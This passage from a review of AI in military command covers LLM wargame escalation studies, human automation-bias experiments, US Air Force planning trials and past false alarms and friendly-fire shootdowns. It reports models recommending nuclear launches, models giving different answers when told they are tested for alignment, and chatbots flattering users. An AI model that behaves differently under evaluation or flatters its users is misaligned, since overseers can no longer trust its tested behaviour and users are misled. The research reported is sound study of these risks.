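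| Change to the model | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model to think about de-escalation worked far better at limiting escalation than telling it what scholars know about the subject. With the best instruction, the escalation score on the final day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without it. Nuclear actions fell to zero, but there had been only about six across the ten original runs. Every version of the game still ended at a higher level of conflict than it began.

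Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence comes from one small model, Mistral-7B, which they chose because it had little safety training and should therefore be hard to restrain. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

Asking a model to reason more can also make it more likely to escalate. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.6, advising a side that was already winning comfortably, recommended a nuclear launch in 40% of runs. When Touchent also told it to write out all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93%. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Elbaum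 and Panter's best instruction may therefore have worked more because it named de-escalation than because it made the model reflect.

### People in command of automated forces

Before language models could take part in crisis simulations, people played them with imaginary autonomous systems. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes one such game and was published by RAND, a US research institute. The players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much those systems did on their own.

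The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, a limited version of the flash war that theorists feared. The players also changed the systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. This is dangerous because letting a system act without permission looks resolute by giving up some control, which also makes an accident more likely.

Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals of de-escalation. Payne's games offer some support. When GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games, its rivals mostly concluded that they could safely push harder. But people make that mistake too, and Payne had no human players for comparison.

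The RAND findings about how players behaved come from a single wargame, and another group might have left the settings alone. The researchers call their report exploratory and recommend more games with other scenarios. The game shows one way people could lose control of events while still giving the orders, but it can't show how often that would happen.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, gave 107 national security experts and players simulated by AI models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts and gave different answers when the scenario changed. The models tested are now several generations old.

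### How much depends on the game

The rules of a game can produce the escalation that researchers report. GPT-5.2 is a good example because it was tested in three of these studies. In Touchent's study, it played an adviser whose leaders, according to the prompt, "expect you to WIN", and a launch brought immediate victory with no chance of retaliation. GPT-5.2 recommended launching in all 90 English runs, including those where its side was already far ahead. In Payne's games, it mostly held back until a deadline made restraint a losing strategy. In the benchmark, which had no winner, it recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers.

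The prompts gave the models a goal, which is a good reason not to read any of these numbers as a model's natural level of aggression. This is less reassuring about military use, because a headquarters will also give its software a goal and could easily include the word "win", which resembles a normal order. Not every model followed the incentive. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a launch only when its side was losing, although launching would have guaranteed victory every time.

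Models may also behave differently because they recognise that nobody will die. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. But telling models that they are being tested can make them less willing to start a war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's own average fell too.

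The sentence also changed which factor most affected the models' answers. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while the number of civilian victims mattered most for 12 with it. A model that is told the purpose of an evaluation could therefore pass it and then give different advice in use.

Chupilkin's experiment also partly answers the complaint that these studies test outdated models. It tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, among others, which are much newer than any model in Payne's tournament, and one sentence still changed their answers. But he asked the models for a number and gave them almost no context, so his results don't show whether newer models would escalate less over a long crisis.

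More realistic scenarios might produce less escalation. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the London defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues that abstract games offer little insight into real escalation. He gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises, then ran it hundreds of times on possible wars over Taiwan and elsewhere. Sides used nuclear weapons mainly when they were about to lose a regional war, and usually in a limited way. Stalemate was more common than victory. The article gives no figures, so readers can't compare his rates with Payne's.

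*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) raises the more basic objection that wargames exist to study human judgment, and a game between models produces data only about models. The paper also explains that models might escalate because of the texts they are trained on. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. The training data includes few of the private discussions in which officials doubt their own threats.

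This objection is strong against anyone who uses such games to predict what presidents will do, but much weaker against anyone who uses them to predict what a piece of software will recommend, because that requires data about models.

### When the model only recommends

In most of these games the model makes the decisions, a role no government proposes to give AI over nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that AI systems don't have the role the studies give them. Payne agrees that nobody wants language models to make nuclear decisions. The results matter for decision support because the models' output reaches the person who does decide.

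A model's preferences can limit a commander's choices through the options it lists. If the software drafts three courses of action and, like Payne's models, never considers a concession, the commander can choose freely among them and still have no option for backing down. A military could require every list to include an option, written by a staff officer, that uses less force than the current plan. Short lists can also leave out compromises. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the options offered, the models did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all subjects, they tended to combine options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

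The model's account of the enemy may matter more than its advice. If an agent mistook an accidental missile launch for a deliberate one and wrote "enemy is escalating" in the shared database, every option on the commander's list would be based on that inference. Having a person make the decision instead of the model would not correct the error.

Sensitivity to wording is easier to deal with. A staff can keep the prompt constant, store it with each recommendation and test the complete system with its real instructions, as Jensen and colleagues advise. Allied staffs who use one model in different languages would have to test it in each language. If designers add an instruction to consider de-escalation, the commander should know, because it will shift the whole list of recommendations. Otherwise, she may correct for caution twice, or not at all.

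None of the games between models included an officer who could refuse a recommendation, so they can't show how many bad recommendations an officer would approve. The people in RAND's game had that authority over their machines, but the crisis still escalated without any of them intending it.

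## Experiments and exercises with people who approve machine recommendations

Researchers can test whether people refuse bad recommendations by giving them a task, offering advice that is sometimes wrong, and counting how often they follow it. Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake in these tests. A person who acts on a machine's wrong advice makes an error of commission, such as approving a strike on a bakery. A person who fails to act because the machine gave no warning makes an error of omission, such as overlooking a launcher the software did not list.

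People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer one's own judgement to a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a fighter pilot who switched off an AI assistant during a Pentagon test because he was convinced it would endanger him. A reviewer who rejected every proposal would never approve a wrong one, so a good test also has to count the correct advice that people reject.

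### Friend or enemy

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten pictures, with seven or ten seconds each. The wings and tail showed which side an aircraft was on, but part of the picture was hidden. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

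People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, how often they changed depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The researchers estimate that those with the least changed 20% of their answers, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they learn more. These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

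*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful viewer could work out the answer from the picture. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of switching to it and civilians had about an 18% chance, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The paper's more prominent figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because their denominator is all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

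Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of rounds and civilians in 45%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. This probably overstates the aversion. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four ninths of them, the AI should have given advice in about 524 rounds. Kahn and colleagues analyse 516, so they seem to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

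The result for wrong advice is more reliable, and it is encouraging for armed forces. But West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar, so the result doesn't show that military training caused the difference between the two groups.

### Random advice about whether to kill

People did much worse when they had no way to check the advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, for about two thirds of a second per image. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

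When the robot's answer differed from theirs, the 135 people in the laboratory version of the experiment changed their answers 58% of the time, and the 423 people online did so 67% of the time. In those cases, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. A machine that only displayed its answers in a text box was almost as persuasive as a talking humanoid robot.

Changing one's answer was reasonable in this experiment. The people in the laboratory who did so had rated their confidence in their first answer at only 49 out of 100 on average, and someone that unsure should defer to any adviser who seems better than chance. They also never found out which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was contradicting them at random. Because people's first answers were right 72% of the time, about 72% of the robot's objections were wrong.

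An officer who can't check a label similarly has to judge the software by how competent it seems. In the aircraft test, where the answer was visible in the picture, young civilians followed wrong AI advice only 18% of the time. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap suggests being able to check the advice matters a great deal.

Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes a January 2026 study from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time examining the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". The article gives no figures, so it is hard to say how common this was.

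The same article reports a Princeton study of how chatbots flatter their users. A popular chatbot's ordinary replies had much the same effect as showing people evidence for what they already believed. They became more confident but no more accurate. An officer who doubts a "command post" label and asks a chatbot about it might therefore become surer of the label without learning anything new about the building.

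### Advice on questions without a right answer

Some recommendations are about what a commander should value, so they can't be checked against facts. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice. About four million civilians would die if they saved all the soldiers, and about six million soldiers would die if they saved all the civilians.

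After the cadets made a first choice, the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. It then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians even if more soldiers died, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original choice. The robot and the human assistant were about equally persuasive.

The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because they took the repeated question as a cue to do so. The result still matters for software that presents recommendations one at a time, because the last one a commander reads may have too much influence. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing the competing considerations together.

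### Air Force staffs against software

The strongest evidence in favour of these systems comes from exercises with serving personnel. In the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), companies spend two weeks in Las Vegas building planning software, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, try it.

In the first DASH, in 2025, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to Executive Gov. The Air Force said the software made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the battle managers used the software second.

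DASH 2, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude, who helps lead the project, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". It adds that in one case 70% of the recommendations were valid, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

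Claude was more cautious and said that some of the software's plans would not have worked. He told The War Zone that the software had, for example, proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. A reviewer needs to know both the weapon and the forecast to catch that mistake.

Checking can also use up much of the time the software saves. If an officer spent two minutes on each of the ten plans, the review would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three plans themselves. She could save time by checking only the plan she preferred, but she would then be choosing from an unchecked list. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 30% of one company's solutions were invalid, it would have produced more than 1,800 bad options, far more than anyone could review individually.

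DASH 3, in September 2025, produced the most impressive result. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to solve broader problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

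If those rates held in war, a commander who accepted every plan would get 30 unworkable plans in 1,000 from the best tool and 520 from the human staff. This is a serious argument against judging the software only by its mistakes, because even a careless reviewer with good software could do better than a careful one with poor human plans.

But the comparison favoured the software in several ways, most of which the project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, described in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the company that scored 97% had converted them all into a form its software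 could use. The comparison also set the best of several tools, at 97%, against the human plans in general, at 48%.

The Air Force scored the plans itself, and the team that ran the experiment is also responsible for developing this kind of software. The published accounts don't explain what made a plan valid or state whether the scorers knew which plans humans had made. Weather had exposed the error Claude described, but DASH 3 did not fully include it. Organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

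The exercises tested planning and not whether the target was right, which is a more important gap for someone who has to approve a strike. In DASH 2 the organisers set the target as part of the problem, so a tool could score 97% and still produce an excellent plan for striking a civilian building. DASH 2 did compare people working alone with people using the software, but the published results do not include how many of the software's bad plans the operators noticed.

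Later exercises have not filled that gap. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that a May 2026 experiment combining several companies' tools again led to faster decisions, but that the Air Force was still analysing the data in July. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports data on the operators' workload but no error rates.

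### Twenty people instead of two thousand

In the US Army's best-known staffing comparison, Kahn and colleagues report that units such as XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. They also report that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but they give no times. Since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100, this may be the same comparison restated. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College study, cites the same research and says only that the work had previously taken "significantly more people".

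Neither account gives an error rate or identifies who judged the two cells' performance comparable. A smaller staff isn't necessarily a worse check, since many of the 2,000 may have been copying data between systems. However, Pfaff explains that people in the older system collected and correlated the information themselves, whereas people in the new one interpret a picture that the software has assembled. Someone who has read the original reports may remember that two of them came from the same drone, but an officer who has seen only the finished picture can't.

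Pfaff also explains why the accuracy of some kinds of output is hard to score. A person can check the label "tank" against the image, but has no similar way to check whether a plan will succeed or what an enemy intends. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was sound, because a good plan can fail and a bad one can succeed by luck. In such cases, people tend to trust output that agrees with their own experience, which makes plausible mistakes especially hard to catch.

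### How many errors get through

Suppose agents make 1,000 proposals and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors stop 30 and let 20 through. If they also reject 95 (10%) of the 950 correct proposals, they approve 875 in total, of which about 2.3% are wrong.

A commander might add a second review to catch the remaining 20 errors. How much this helps depends on why the first reviewers missed them.

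| Why the first reviewers missed 20 errors | Second review | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Haste or tiredness | Same display, catching 60% of what remains | 8 |
| Everything on the display supports the error | Same display | 20 |
| Everything on the display supports the error | Independent source that exposes 75% of such errors | 5 |

The second row covers circular inference, where a second reviewer sees the same agreement on the display as the first reviewer did. An independent source might be a patrol's report or footage from a drone the software did not direct, but not another database that may have copied the label.

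The figures of 60% and 75% are assumptions. No published experiment has measured how many errors military reviewers catch with each kind of source.

More accurate software can reduce harm even if it makes reviewers less careful. If only 1% of the 1,000 proposals were wrong, and reviewers trusted the software so much that they caught only 20% of the errors, 8 would get through instead of 20. But if the software's speed also led the force to consider 10,000 proposals, 80 errors would get through. A commander who knows only the error rate can't tell whether fewer errors are getting through.

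### What an exercise can't reproduce

In the aircraft and missile experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. A system that is wrong 5% of the time would give its reviewers long runs of correct proposals, which can make them less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' whole survey also took a median of 12 minutes, so their low error rate may understate the errors people would make with a reliable system late in a long shift.

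Real stakes could make people more careful or less. Holbrook and colleagues found that people were less willing to change their answer if they had first identified the targets as civilians, even though nobody could die. An officer might be even more reluctant before a real strike, but she might also fear that a launcher will kill her own soldiers while she hesitates. Experiments on students and online participants can't show which pressure would be stronger. The participants also had only seven or ten seconds per picture, which matches only the shortest review times reported from combat, and those times are disputed.

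The volunteers in these experiments had no superior waiting for more targets, but a former senior military official told Washington Technology that after about two weeks of a conflict, forces have worked through their prepared targets and start demanding new ones. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures required personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy deserved, the resulting errors would come from the organisation, even if its officers had no automation bias.

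Their test also could not detect errors of omission, because participants never had to notice anything the adviser had omitted. A reviewer of proposed targets would make such an error by missing a launcher that the software left off the list. The DASH exercises used serving personnel and more realistic tasks, but unclassified substitutes for the military's real networks and weapons data. Mid-career officers might do better than cadets because they have more experience, or worse because they learned their profession before AI was common.

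### Changing the screen or the reviewer

A common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This may help less than expected, because everyone in the aircraft and missile experiments gave an answer first, and most people in the missile experiments still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Neither study included a group that saw the advice first, so answering first may have helped somewhat. Recording the first judgement would also let investigators see each case in which a reviewer changed her mind.

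Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing the advice only when somebody asks for it. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in AI, though the task was planning healthy meals. Reviewers also need evidence to consider while they deliberate, so in targeting, deliberation would help most if they saw the raw footage before the software's label.

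Drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs make users question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Links to sources also help little if, as in the *MemDoctor* experiments, they lead only to a stored record that contains the error. A useful display would instead show which items come from the same original observation, but none of these experiments tested that design on people.

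Telling reviewers how well a system has performed in tests also has mixed effects. Cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested than when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers chose whether the advice was right without regard to that description, so the cadets could not use it to judge accuracy. Relying on test results is sensible when the tests were sound and their conditions resemble the current battlefield. Otherwise, a trained officer who pays attention to the results could be easier to mislead than a civilian who ignores them.

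Training is the most popular remedy, and the cadets' results are consistent with the idea that it works. A proper test would randomly assign similar officers to different courses and then give them the same wrong machine recommendations. CSET recommends formal examinations for people who use these systems in lethal operations, regular recertification of their units and a record of incidents. These precautions are sensible, but their effect on errors is unknown.

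Armed forces could measure that effect in their own exercises by mixing in proposals they know to be wrong. Some should contain visible faults, such as recommending an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, and others should rest on a false label that every item on the screen supports. The share of these that officers caught would replace the assumed 60% in the example above. There is little sign that anyone is collecting such data. Washington Technology found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect the people who use them. A former official who had worked on deploying AI in combat thought this might be because of the rush to deploy the models.

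## What accident inquiries found in earlier automated systems

Investigators of several military incidents between 1979 and 2003 reconstructed what the computers displayed and how officers and crews responded. Unlike volunteers in an experiment, these people could not assume that nobody would die if they accepted bad advice. None of the systems could learn, but each incident involved a false picture of the situation and people who had only minutes, or less, to decide whether to act on it.

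### NORAD, November 1979: a test that looked like an attack

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) gathered satellite and radar reports in its computers inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, and sent warnings to other command posts. On 9 November 1979, its screens falsely showed a mass Soviet missile attack because output from software being tested on the computers, which simulated such an attack, had reached the live warning display.

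The false attack was convincing because its designers had meant it to resemble a real one. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that it looked like an all-out strike and didn't seem like a local fault because it appeared at more than one command post. But Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon were seeing the same simulation as NORAD, so their screens were not independent warnings.

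The test data ran for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, and NORAD took eight minutes from when the data first appeared to become confident that no attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. In a later briefing, included in the National Security Archive's collection of declassified records *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD officers said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

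The best-known story about the alarm may describe a later one. According to a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, later US defence secretary, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but the hour and the figure of 2,200 would also fit a false alarm in June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. and in which twos appeared in place of zeros.

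NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. In March 1980 its commander, Hartinger, wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition, although he could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error. Nothing on the screens distinguished computer-generated data from sensor data. Errors in which software treats its own inferences as observations have a similar cause, although the data in this case came from a simulation and not from an inference by the system.

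### NORAD, June 1980: twos in place of zeros

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reconstructs the next false alarms, which had a different cause, for the US Senate. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines towards the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw no launches, and SAC's duty controller told bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

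The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Soon SAC's display showed land-based missiles approaching, and later the Pentagon's command centre received indications of submarine-launched missiles.

Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers didn't follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers.

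Only the check against the sensors would reliably expose a circular inference. A "command post" label that has spread through a shared database looks the same on every screen and fits a plausible account of events. The simulation of November 1979 was also coherent and appeared on several screens, so neither of the other two checks would have exposed it.

The fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. To test its communication lines, NORAD continuously sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the mistake because they had no display of what the equipment was sending.

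The response continued after officers had recognised that the warning was false. The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of more senior officers, partly to make sure they all knew there was no threat. But calling the conference automatically triggered precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. It stayed in the air for several hours. This was a small cascade caused by written procedure instead of software.

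On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missile warnings returned at 3:38 p.m., and SAC's crews started their engines again.

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, the auditing agency of the US Congress, examined both years' failures and judged them preventable. It blamed procedural errors and too few software checks on outgoing messages, and found no evidence that the rules for buying computers had caused the false alarms. By then NORAD had made several changes, most of which protected what is now called provenance. It had built a separate test centre for $16 million, so that simulations no longer ran on the live system. New software compared each outgoing message with its source data, staff could see what they were sending, and line tests no longer looked like attack warnings.

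Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had recognised the machine's error, but they also asked whether the controllers would have recognised a real attack that began amid stray data. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officers might have gone further if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. GAO told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

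### Why a warning needs two kinds of sensor

The check that settled the matter in 1980 follows a design rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two sensors that detect different physical effects to confirm a missile. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars detect radio waves reflected from the missile. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the US military requires confirmation from two such sources before it launches a retaliatory strike.

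The rule guards against data the system generates itself, because a record inside a computer produces no heat and reflects no radar. A realistic simulation may include false readings from both kinds of sensor, so someone has to compare reports taken directly from the sensors, before they pass through a shared computer. SAC already received data on submarine-launched missiles directly from satellites and radar as well as through NORAD. After June 1980, its duty officer had instructions to compare the direct data with NORAD's, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

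Two kinds of sensor that fail independently will rarely report the same false attack. In 1979, NORAD and the other command posts held 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. If a radar falsely supported one such detection in 1,000 by chance, the two kinds of sensor would agree on a false attack about once every 13 years. But if both reports passed through the same computer, a single fault in it could make them agree at any time.

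Detecting a missile with two sensors may not make its purpose clear. On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines launched four missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one seemed to include the United States. That missile was real, so confirming it with another sensor would not have corrected the mistake about where it was going.

Targeting more often has this second problem. Drone footage and intercepted radio bursts are physically different kinds of evidence, but even together they would fit a taxi dispatch office just as well as a command post.

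### The Tornado: a real aircraft that the computer misclassified

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot battery's computer classified it as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes several failures that combined. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, which answers coded radio queries, had a fault the airmen didn't know about. The battery could have queried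 a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew also lacked the wider picture of nearby friendly aircraft.

The crew may have counted the missing IFF reply twice. The computer used the lack of a reply as one criterion for identifying a hostile missile, and the summary also lists an IFF query before the launch, which got no reply. Someone watching the screen could have taken "missile" and "no reply" as two separate reasons to fire, although the "missile" classification already depended partly on the lack of a reply.

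Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew believed a missile was about to hit them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules.

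### The F/A-18: an order to get ready

The second shooting happened despite a safeguard that commanders had added after the first. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they kept the system in automatic mode but had launchers put on standby to allow a second look before any launch. In automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, but it can't fire from a launcher on standby.

On 2 April 2003 two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied both shootings, believes the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the officer did not realise that making a launcher ready would remove the last obstacle to firing. The system fired and killed Lieutenant Nathan White in a US Navy F/A-18.

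Accounts of the original error differ. In 2017 Hawley wrote that electromagnetic interference had created a radar track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor's own seeker then found the jet. His 2007 report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, instead describes the F/A-18 itself as misclassified. Central Command found that operators at both batteries and the command centre mistook the jet for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* notes that Central Command's public summary did not explain why the batteries made this mistake.

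If interference was the cause, the agreement between the batteries meant little, because the same interference can affect two radars of the same type. An embedded reporter quoted in the AI Incident Database described Patriot operators wondering whether to believe the "spurious targets" they saw during the war, some of which didn't exist.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three weaknesses behind the Patriot incidents. Identification friend or foe (IFF) worked poorly, as it had in many exercises. The air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's procedures were also largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. This approach was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

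During the war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. US batteries also wrongly fired on two aircraft, which amounts to one in 20,500 flights but 18% of the batteries' 11 engagements. Where real targets are rare, software can misjudge very few of the objects it detects and still be wrong about a large share of those it proposes to attack.

The automatic mode also had benefits. The Defense Science Board judged that eight of the nine missile engagements had succeeded and that the ninth probably had, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Board therefore recommended more operator oversight and control rather than a return to manual operation. Hawley also accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot.

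Hawley's 2007 report found that operational tests had already revealed problems with classification, so operators could have been warned. But developers had not fully fixed the problems, and information about them had not reached operator training. The general who asked for the study wondered how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley later concluded that a system supervised by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Army's training therefore contributed to automation bias, along with individual operators' own thinking.

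Patriot's radar also led a friendly aircraft to attack a Patriot battery. An F-16 pilot received an automated warning that a radar had targeted the aircraft, assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it. The warning led to the strike only because the pilot misjudged whose radar it was.

### USS Vincennes: correct data, misread

The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 is the clearest evidence against treating people as the reliable part of an automated system. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and the captain ordered two missiles fired at it, killing all 290 people on board.

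Investigators found that the Vincennes' crew had misread data from Aegis, the ship's radar and computer system. Navy leaders had feared that the inquiry would blame Aegis itself, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew believed the airliner was descending at a fighter's speed, when it was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the data tapes show that the airliner broadcast a civilian identification code throughout. People in the ship's command centre reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s.

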